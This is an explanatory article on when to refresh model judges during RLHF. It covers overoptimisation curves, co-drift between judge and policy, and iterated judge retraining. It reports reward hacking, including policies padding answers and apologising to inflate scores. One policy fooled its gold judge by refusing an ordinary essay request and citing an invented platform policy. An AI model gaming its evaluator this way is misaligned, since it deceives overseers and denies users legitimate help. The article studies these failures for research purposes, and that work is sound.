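# When to refresh a model judge during training: fixed schedules and drift-triggered updates

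## The judge, the policy and the decision to refresh

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can grade a sum or a piece of code, but not a summary or a piece of advice. Paying people to grade every answer in a long run would be too slow and expensive, so developers use a second model, called the model judge, or judge for short. The model being trained is called the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

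A judge approximates human judgment from a limited sample of it, and the policy keeps changing while the judge is in use. A judge that ranked answers well at the start of a run can therefore rank them badly later. Developers can refresh the judge partway through by retraining it, rewording its instructions or replacing it, but it is difficult to know when a refresh is worth it. Each refresh requires labels and computing time, and refreshes that come too often or use bad labels can let the judge and policy drift together away from what people want (co-drift).

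### The training loop

The best-known version of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first teach a base model to answer questions, then train a judge on human comparisons between answers, and then start the loop:

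1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt.
3. The judge reads each prompt with its answer and returns a number.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The changed policy answers the next batch.

A run often goes through thousands of batches, sometimes millions. The judge usually gives the whole answer a single score, so the policy gets no direct information about which sentence earned it. In the standard recipe, people contribute only before the loop begins. InstructGPT's training used 33,000 prompts for the judge and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and during reinforcement learning the judge was the only source of information about quality.

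### How a judge arrives at a score

The commonest judge is a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number in place of text. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a note of which answer a person preferred. Comparisons are easier to give than marks out of ten, and raters apply them more consistently. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the pairs to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

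P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, and the correction to the weights is larger in the second case. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and scores from before and after a retraining are not directly comparable.

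A prompted judge needs no preference data. Developers give a general-purpose language model written instructions, a prompt and one or more answers, and ask for a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known example from MT-Bench, a test for chat models, in which the judge must compare two answers, explain its comparison and then choose A, B or a tie. The judge must also ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. Lambert reports that such judges tend to trail trained reward models on benchmarks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find the reverse in some reasoning tasks, where judges that write out a critique typically beat score-only judges built on the same base model, though they score more slowly. The two findings come from different tasks, so both may well be right.

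A rubric judge uses a list of checkable requirements written for one prompt, such as "names exactly five artifacts". A language model decides whether the answer meets each requirement. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest reward, the share of requirements passed, so an answer meeting seven of eight scores 0.875. *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives each requirement a weight and divides the total by the highest attainable score; a requirement can also describe a known trick for gaining reward. In one variant from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge reads the whole list at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which brings back some of the vagueness the list was meant to remove.

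### A judge that slightly overrates long answers

Suppose a reward model's only fault is that it scores a 300-word answer 0.2 higher than an equally good 200-word answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the longer answer a 55% chance of being preferred when it should be 50%. A test on a couple of hundred pairs could easily miss the difference.

The fault is realistic. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. Lambert also lists wordy, confident answers that score well but help no one among the typical results of training too hard against a judge. But training against a judge doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run with a rubric judge in which the average answer became a third shorter, from 1,097 tokens to 733 (a token is a word or part of a word), while the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out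 of 81.

The usual restraint on such faults is the KL penalty, which limits how far they can move the policy but does not correct the judge. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The training program estimates it by taking the policy's own answers and averaging the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference. The result is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely give. Training then maximises the average score minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the exact optimal policy, which gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.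 For the length-biased judge with β at 0.1, the 0.2 advantage multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e², or about 7.4. With β at 0.05 the factor is about 55. A real run may stop well short of that solution, but factors this large can make a fault too small to show up in a test obvious in the policy.

### Gold judges

To find out whether answers have really improved, researchers need to compare the judge's scores with a better standard. Human ratings provide one, but a careful experiment needs a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a gold judge, a reward model of 6 billion parameters whose scores were treated as the truth. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.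 They then trained policies against the smaller judges and scored the results with the gold judge. The gold scores were not used to train the policies. The researchers observed overoptimisation: the training judge's score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run earlier, since the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the strength of the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

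Most experiments on judges during training depend on some substitute of this kind. Lambert describes one that needs fewer resources, in which researchers split the preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, and use one for the reward and the other only as a check. Both methods can miss a fault that the two judges share. If both overrate length, for example, the answers can keep getting longer while both judges' scores rise.

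### Drift without any change in the judge

A judge can lose accuracy during training even if its weights, prompt and rubric stay the same. Accuracy here is the probability that the judge ranks two of the policy's answers as people would. It therefore depends on both the judge and the policy, and each training step changes the policy.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to coverage. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write roughly 10^450 different answers of 100 tokens, and the people labelling data see a tiny fraction of them. Many scoring functions fit the labelled examples perfectly, but almost all of them give wrong scores elsewhere. Liu and Xu's survey reports that score-only judges in particular often lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of what they score shifts. For the length-biased judge, the answers in the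 labelled pairs might all have been between 150 and 350 words long. Once the policy writes 700 words, the judge is extrapolating, and its error may be much larger than the original 0.2. A judge is stale when it is less accurate on the policy's present outputs than on those it was built for. The policy also tends to move towards the judge's errors, since errors in its favour are rewarded as much as real improvements are.

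Rubric judges can also go stale when they no longer distinguish between answers. *EvoRubrics* starts from the observation that this happens to fixed rubrics as the policy evolves. If every answer to a prompt passes all eight requirements in a rubric, every answer scores 1.0, and the policy learns nothing from the scores even though each verdict may be correct.

### What a refresh can change, and who supplies the labels

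The most direct way to refresh a judge is to retrain its weights on newly labelled answers from the current policy. The idea dates from the start of modern RLHF. In the 2017 Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward predictor kept learning from human comparisons while the agent trained. For the length-biased judge, developers would collect comparisons between long and short answers of similar quality and retrain the judge on them.

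Developers can update a prompted or rubric judge by changing its text without changing its weights, for instance by adding a requirement that the answer contain no padding. Some systems automate this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a generator refines the rubrics at every training step using the policy's latest answers and discards any rubrics that no longer separate good answers from bad. *EvoRubrics* trains its rubric generator alongside the policy.

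Developers can also replace the whole judge model, which is quick but changes many things at once. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small policy on medical and scientific questions with each of five judge models, and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in final scores. Each policy kept one judge throughout, so the study didn't measure the effect of a mid-run swap, but it does suggest that a new judge has faults of its own, not just fewer of the old judge's.

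New labels can come from people, a stronger model or the judge itself. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about one dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than model labels. However, if the judge learned its bias toward longer answers from hurried raters, more labels from the same raters will preserve it. If the bias came from a shortage of long answers in the data, more human labels should reduce it. A stronger model may share the bias. The judge's own labels are nearly free, but they would make this bias worse. If the judge labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner, a 55% preference for the longer of two equally good answers becomes a label that favours the longer one every time.

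### Keep or refresh

A developer can treat the choice of when to refresh the judge as a control problem. At each training step, the developer either keeps the judge or refreshes it, aiming for the final policy that people would rate highest within the budgets for labels and compute. The decision should depend on the judge's accuracy on the policy's current answers, which the developer can't observe directly. The judge's own scores don't measure this accuracy, because they rise in both healthy and failing runs. Checking the judge against human opinion gives an estimate, but it uses labels that could have gone into the next refresh.

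As a rough guide, 10,000 comparisons at Lambert's prices cost at least $10,000 from people and less than $100 from a model. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If each refresh needed that many, 20,000 human labels would cover at most ten refreshes, with none left for checks. A judge that already works probably needs fewer, since the refresh only has to correct one fault, but how many fewer will depend on the fault.

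The amount of compute needed depends on the type of judge. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that a full rubric needs more judge requests as the number of criteria grows, so a refresh that adds requirements increases the requests at every later step. The *Autorubric* run, with 402 prompts (a fifth of them kept for validation) and about seven criteria each, cost roughly 12 dollars in judge fees for 50 training steps. At that scale, labels are scarcer than compute, but this may not be true for a run of many thousands of steps with a large judge.

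The simplest strategy is never to refresh. A frozen judge needs no new labels, and it may be good enough for a short run or one that a strong KL penalty keeps close to the reference model. With the length-biased judge, answers would grow longer until the KL penalty outweighed the extra score.

A developer can instead refresh the judge on a fixed schedule, with a refresh interval of, say, 500 steps. The developer then doesn't need to monitor the judge and can budget for the refreshes in advance. But this schedule uses labels even when the judge is still sound, and if answers start to lengthen just after a refresh, the policy trains on the judge's faulty scores for nearly 500 more steps.

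Refreshing on evidence requires a trigger, a rule that starts a refresh when some monitored quantity crosses a threshold. For the length-biased judge, the rule might be to refresh when the average answer has grown by half. If the threshold is too high, the policy will already have learned to pad its answers by the time the refresh starts, a problem called detection delay. A threshold that is too low may cause a false alarm, in which the trigger fires when answers have grown only because the policy has begun to explain its reasoning properly. The refresh then uses labels on a judge that has no new fault.

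## How an unchanged judge becomes exploitable

A frozen judge needs no new labels, so the case for refreshing it depends on how soon the policy's changing answers expose its errors.

### From familiar answers to overrated ones

Developers usually build the judge's training pairs from answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that the judge typically matches the policy only for the first update. As training moves the policy away from those early answers, even unlimited labels on them would not generally restore the match.

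Unfamiliar answers alone would only make the judge's scores less reliable, but selecting for high scores turns that unreliability into a bias. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent random error. An answer can then score highly because it is good or because the error is in its favour, and training rewards both. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are normally distributed, the true gain is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, a rise of 1 in the judge's score brings a real improvement of 0.8. The policy is worse than its score suggests but keeps improving, so random error of this kind can't explain why quality eventually falls.

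Quality falls only if the judge's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to features that correlate with quality in the training pairs but not outside them. For the length-biased judge, extra words may have added information in the training pairs but only padding in the much longer answers that come later.

One of the researchers' examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They drew many answers from a fixed policy and kept the one a small judge scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. With 10 answers, the winner was "A sponge", which the small judge scored at 0.23 and the gold judge at 0.48. With 100, the winner was a description of a tornado, which the small judge scored at 0.90 and the gold judge at −0.34. With 30,000, the winner was a pothole, which the gold judge rated slightly above the sponge.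 Results for single questions are this erratic, and the smooth decline appears only in averages over many questions.

Reinforcement learning selects for high-scoring answers at every step, so a rare fault can spread through all the policy's answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, which inflated its rewards, and the training run collapsed.

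### The overoptimisation curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the rise and fall of the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score, measured from zero at the start, is approximately

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm. The constant α describes how much real improvement the judge's signal carries, and β describes how quickly that improvement erodes. To find the peak, differentiate and set the result to zero:

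R′(d) = α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1 and d = exp(α/β − 1).

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of β times the peak distance. The gold score returns to zero at the distance where log d = α/β, which is always e (about 2.72) times the peak distance.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3 (values chosen for convenience, not measured), the gold score peaks at d = exp(2.33), or about 10.3, which is a KL divergence of about 106 nats. The score falls back to its starting value near d = 28, or about 786 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

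The formula is a fit to data, and it cannot hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Its counterpart for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd), passed a stricter test, because the researchers chose it using data up to about 6 nats and it then predicted results up to about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gave the reinforcement-learning formula some support outside its original setting by fitting the same form to methods that train a policy directly from preference pairs, with no separate judge. The study used win rates assigned by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that fixing one known fault may not be enough.

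Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The formula also implies that a policy at x times the peak distance has x(1 − log x) of the peak gold score, which is 85% at half the distance and 61% at twice the distance. It is therefore better to refresh the judge before the peak. A developer who does so at half the peak distance has missed little, and the run can go on improving with the new judge. Waiting until twice the distance loses well over a third of the gain, and the overoptimised policy may be hard to recover.

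The judge's own score rises both before and after the peak, so it does not show where the peak is. In these experiments, the score eventually grew roughly linearly with d. Estimating α and β requires gold scores or human ratings from the run.

### What moves the peak

The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so modest differences between judges shift the peak substantially. Gao and colleagues found that α hardly changed with judge size, while β fell smoothly as judges grew. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to about 403.

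More training data also helps, but probably slowly. Gao and colleagues saw better gold scores with more comparisons and found no tidy law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain over the starting policy is about

σ √(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread in answer quality, K the KL divergence the policy may use, M the number of comparisons, and p a measure of how much the comparisons for one prompt reveal about others. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by log 10, or only 2.3 nats.

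They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judge with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Their largest setting, choosing the best of 8,192 answers, uses only about 8 nats of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning uses far more than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so these figures can't be treated as limits for a training run. Because all the comparisons came from the starting model, the result suggests that more labels of the same kind would allow little further improvement, but it doesn't show how much labels on the policy's current answers would help.

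The policy matters too, although the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but they compared only these two sizes. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) planted a fault in the reward by giving a bonus of half a standard deviation to any answer containing the word "absolutely". It then compared policies that write out their thinking before answering with policies that answer directly. The thinking policies exploited the bonus sooner, though both kinds ended up exploiting it almost as much as they could. A judge that holds up for 1,000 steps with one policy may therefore become exploitable sooner with another.

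### Reasoning judges and a fooled gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking differences between judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its grades to train smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a grade directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and grades (distillation), then trained on the grades with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

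Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking severely. Most reached their training judge's maximum grade while their gold grades fell. Larger non-reasoning judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as the earlier work would predict, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold grades did fall, though less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

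A conventional accuracy test would not have predicted which judges failed. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect, and how the policies' gold grades changed.

| Judge in the study by Liu and colleagues | Agreement | Gold grades in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
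| 4B, reasoning, without distillation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement on a fixed set, but they had opposite outcomes. Agreement measures how well a judge performs on that set, and the policies soon produced outputs unlike those in it.

When the researchers read the answers behind the rising gold grades, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge was tricking the gold judge. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade the request. It then added a marker to signal the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented platform policy that banned exactly this kind of essay. The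 gold judge treated the invented policy as genuine and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the model's answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

The trick also worked on a second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, used here to grade the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. The policies that began from Qwen models did not match it.

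So the reasoning judges did not clearly last longer. They may have become exploitable in a way that the gold judge could not detect, perhaps because they had learned their reasoning from that judge. The absence of a peak in gold grades is therefore weak evidence that a judge is still sound. The rapid climb also began after hundreds of uneventful steps, so a developer who checked at step 500 and found nothing wrong would have had little warning.

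It is also unsettled whether reasoning judges give better results even by the gold judge's standard. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that output only a verdict with judges that think first, using Elo ratings (scores computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons) assigned by a gold judge. The answer-only judges produced the higher peak rating in 7 of 8 matched settings. The exception was a 0.6-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, where the peak was 1,048 with thinking and 1,013 without. Differences in how the two groups trained their thinking judges may explain the conflict, since Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges lost the advantage without distillation.

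### A judge whose error stayed flat

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports a judge that showed no sign of decay. Its scores are meant to be probabilities, so about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The judge, a model of about 26 billion parameters, reads a maths problem and an answer and assigns probabilities to "correct" and "incorrect". It does this twice, once with the options in each order, and the program averages the results to remove any preference for the first or second position. A formula with two constants then adjusts the average. The researchers fitted the constants on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze them. With the published values, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of about 0.71, and 0.5 becomes about 0.36.

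They used this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and checked every training answer against the answer key, which the judge never saw. Over 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, and the gap did not widen. Accuracy on MATH500, a held-out problem set, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on a random reward reached only 72.8%, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores.

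But 25,600 answers is only 100 steps at 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, and the run used one random seed and one subject. The policies in the reasoning-judge experiments needed at least 700 steps before their gold grades rose sharply. The 100-step study also tested a comparison judge, which used the same underlying model and calibration procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. Its gap was about twice as large, at 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth, yet it showed no sign of exploitation either. The flat line could mean that 100 steps were too few to reveal a weakness in either judge.

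Changing the problems had a much larger effect than those 100 steps. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, while the true share of correct answers was 0.17. Its scores had been slightly too low and were now too high, although its weights and constants had not changed. In tests on fixed sets of answers, 87% of the maths answers it scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 74% of the code answers. Refitting the two constants on 100 labelled code answers cut the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. This refresh takes little work, but it only rescales the scores, so a wrong answer that the judge ranks above a right one will stay above it.

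### One interval for several judges

A developer who uses the same refresh interval for every judge is assuming that they all decay at about the same speed. The overoptimisation curve gives an idea of how much worse a policy could get if that assumption is wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that three judges share α = 1 but have different values of β, and that d grows by 1 every 100 steps. The last column shows the state of each policy at step 1,000, when its judge is refreshed.

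| β | KL divergence at the peak | Step at the peak | Gold score at step 1,000, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 403 nats | about 2,010 | 85%, still rising |
| 0.30 | 106 nats | about 1,030 | nearly 100% |
| 0.40 | 20 nats | about 450 | 44%, falling |

The interval barely suits the middle judge. The first judge could have been used for several hundred more steps, so refreshing it now uses labels earlier than necessary. Training against the third has been doing damage for more than half the interval. Measuring the interval in nats would account for policies that move at different speeds, but one interval still would not suit all three judges, because their peaks are at 20, 106 and 403 nats.

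Real runs are likely to be less orderly than the table. A change in the mix of problems can alter a judge's error without any further training, and a policy can find a new way to exploit the judge late in a run that had shown no problems. An interval that worked for one judge on one task is therefore only a reasonable first guess for a similar pairing. If a developer has to use a single interval everywhere, it is safer to set it for the judge and task that fail soonest and accept some unnecessary refreshes on the others.

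## What a refresh changes, and what goes wrong when refreshes come too often

A refresh replaces a judge whose faults the developer partly knows with one whose faults nobody has seen yet. A single interval short enough for the judge that fails soonest will refresh other judges before they need it, which risks more than wasted labels. The new judge depends on labels that may be few, unbalanced or copied from the old judge, so the choice of labels can matter more than the refresh interval.

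### Four rounds of retraining

The most detailed evidence on repeated refreshes comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran the whole cycle of labelling, judge training and policy training four times. The policy had 410 million parameters and the judges had 70 or 160 million. A gold judge with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. Each round had four steps:

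1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold judge chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new judge learned from these choices. It started from the same base model every time, not from the previous judge.
4. The policy trained against the new judge for 6,000 steps of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), with a very weak KL penalty.

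The researchers measured gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps and ran most settings with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, a policy that restarted from its original weights could move just as far and keep a positive gold score. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

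Average scores also showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the judge's scores with that of the gold scores, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first. The later judges probably also became less reliable as the policy moved away from the answers they were trained on, but more slowly than the first judge did.

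### What to carry from one round to the next

A developer who retrains a judge has to decide which labels to use, whether to keep using the old judges, and which checkpoint to restart the policy from. Wolf and colleagues varied each of these choices.

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats |
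| Judge | Newest judge; mean or minimum of all judges' scores; one judge with averaged weights | Little difference with 70M judges; with 160M judges, the mean and the minimum came close to pooling by round four |
| Policy | Original weights; latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | Original weights were the most robust |

The results for preference data help explain why refreshing worked. A judge trained only on the newest round had no more labels than the first judge, yet it held up much better at high KL divergence, so fresh answers helped even without extra data, although this setting had only four seeds. A sample of the same size drawn from all rounds did slightly better again, so older answers were still somewhat useful. Pooling everything did best, and by the fourth round it gave the judge four times as many comparisons. Most of the advantage of pooling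 seems to come from this larger amount of data, which also makes judge training take longer with every round.

Old answers may be useful because a policy that restarts from its original weights will write similar answers again. If the length-biased judge learned only from the latest 700-word answers, it would have little basis for scoring the 200-word answers that the restarted policy writes first.

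The policy's starting point had more serious consequences. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original weights improved every round with the data combined in the same way, so the judge's training data can't explain the failure. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become so uniform after prolonged training that further training had little variety to select from. The blended policies improved on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover even with blending.

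A refresh corrects the judge but does not undo what the policy learned from the old judge. Restarting the policy undoes that, but it also throws away real progress and limits the policy to what it can learn in one round.

The experiment did not test what happens when label quality declines, because the gold judge supplied the labels in every round. Every round also lasted 6,000 steps. Three refreshes clearly beat none, but the results don't show whether seven refreshes, 3,000 steps apart, would have done better or worse than three.

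There is also no theoretical guarantee that repeated refreshing converges. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a performatively stable model from research on predictions that change what they predict. A judge is stable in this sense if retraining it on answers from a policy optimised against it produces the same judge. Repeated retraining is known to converge steadily to such a judge if the training loss is well behaved and a small change in the judge causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks the second condition, because a slightly different judge can lead to a very different policy.

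A stable judge can still be wrong if the labels used to retrain it contain the same error every time.

### How judge and policy drift together

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and converge on shared blind spots without removing them. Their survey presents this as one part of a general hypothesis about reward hacking. The length-biased judge shows how such co-drift could happen:

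1. The judge slightly overrates long answers, and the policy's answers grow from 200 words to 500.
2. The developer collects new answers for a refresh. Nearly all of them are long, so the new data contain few examples of a good short answer.
3. To save money, the developer lets the current judge label most of the pairs. In pairs of equal quality, the longer answer wins.
4. The new judge learns the preference for length from its training labels. What began as an accident of the first dataset is now a consistent pattern in the data.
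5. The policy trains against the new judge, and its answers grow to 700 words.
6. The developer tests the new judge on held-out pairs from the same batch. Agreement is high, because the old judge labelled those pairs too.

A frozen judge gives the developer a fixed standard for comparing later answers, but in co-drift the standard moves with the policy. The usual checks don't reveal this, because the policy's scores rise, the judge agrees with its test labels, and each refresh changes the judge only a little. The problem shows up only when someone outside the loop reads the answers.

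### A toy model of label source and frequency

A toy model can separate the effect of the label source from the effect of refreshing often. Its numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

Let b be the judge's bias just after a refresh, expressed as the extra reward it gives to a padded answer. Before the next refresh, the policy moves into less familiar territory and the bias grows by d. A share h of the new labels then comes from people, whose labels have no bias in this model. The rest come from the current judge and carry its full bias, b + d. If the new judge learns the average bias of its labels, its bias is

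b′ = (1 − h)(b + d).

The bias stops changing when b′ equals b. Setting b = (1 − h)(b + d) gives hb = (1 − h)d, so the bias settles at

b = (1 − h)d / h.

The table starts from an unbiased judge and adds d = 0.1 in each cycle.

| Human share of new labels (h) | Bias after 1 refresh | After 5 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
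| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.00 | None |

When people supply half the labels, the bias stays about as small as the drift of a single cycle. When they supply a tenth, it levels off at nine times that size, and when they supply none, it grows for as long as the run continues. But after one refresh, the biases in the last two rows differ by only 0.01, so a developer who tested the judge then could hardly tell whether its bias would level off or keep growing.

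In this model, refreshing more often does not cause co-drift. Shorter cycles give the policy less time to move, so suppose that halving the interval between refreshes also halves d. If h stays at 0.5, the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so more frequent refreshes help. If h is zero, the bias grows half as much per cycle over twice as many cycles, so it reaches the same level by the end of the run.

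When the supply of human labels is fixed, refreshing more often can make the judge slightly worse. Suppose the developer doubles the number of refreshes, keeps each batch of labels the same size, and fills the gaps with the judge's own labels. The human share then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The refreshes are closer together, so d falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but the limit still rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Doubling the number of refreshes again raises it to 0.175.

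Using only human labels avoids this problem, but it leaves fewer labels for each refresh. The 20,000 comparisons that covered ten refreshes at 2,000 each would cover a hundred at 200 each. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so if 2,000 labels leave a typical error of 0.1, 200 labels leave about 0.32. Going from ten refreshes to a hundred would cut the drift per cycle from 0.1 to 0.01 but add about 0.22 of random error.

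That calculation assumes that each judge learns only from its own batch. Pooling the labels would remove much of the penalty, because the last of the hundred judges would learn from all 20,000. Adjusting the existing judge slightly instead of retraining it from scratch has a similar effect, because the judge keeps most of what it learned earlier. Random errors also differ from one refresh to the next, so they may average out if the policy changes very little under each judge. If the policy changes a lot under each judge, it can exploit each one's errors in turn.

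The model optimistically assumes that human labels have no bias and that the judge passes on its own bias without amplifying it.

### Frequent updates when a program can check the answer

In mathematics, researchers can test frequent updating without self-labelling, because a program can check final answers against an answer key. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that frequent updating can fail even then. Their judge estimates, at every point in a solution, how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer. During policy training, they updated the judge on the policy's newest solutions, which a program had marked right or wrong.

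With a Llama-3.2-1B policy, plain updating quickly pushed the judge's accuracy towards chance. This loss of accuracy then hurt the policy, whose training reward fell below that of a run with a frozen judge.

The researchers blame an imbalance in the labels. They had first trained the judge on pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The new data had whatever mix of correct and incorrect solutions the policy produced, and on easy problems most were correct. A judge can do well on this data by learning which problems are easy, without learning to tell a good solution from a bad one.

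Gao, Chen and colleagues tested two corrections. The first gives more weight to the rarer outcome. If three of four solutions to a problem are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.25 and the incorrect one gets 0.75, so the two outcomes count equally. The second adjusts the judge's predictions for the policy's success rate on each problem, so the judge has to learn what distinguishes one solution from another. Either correction stabilised training, and using both worked best.

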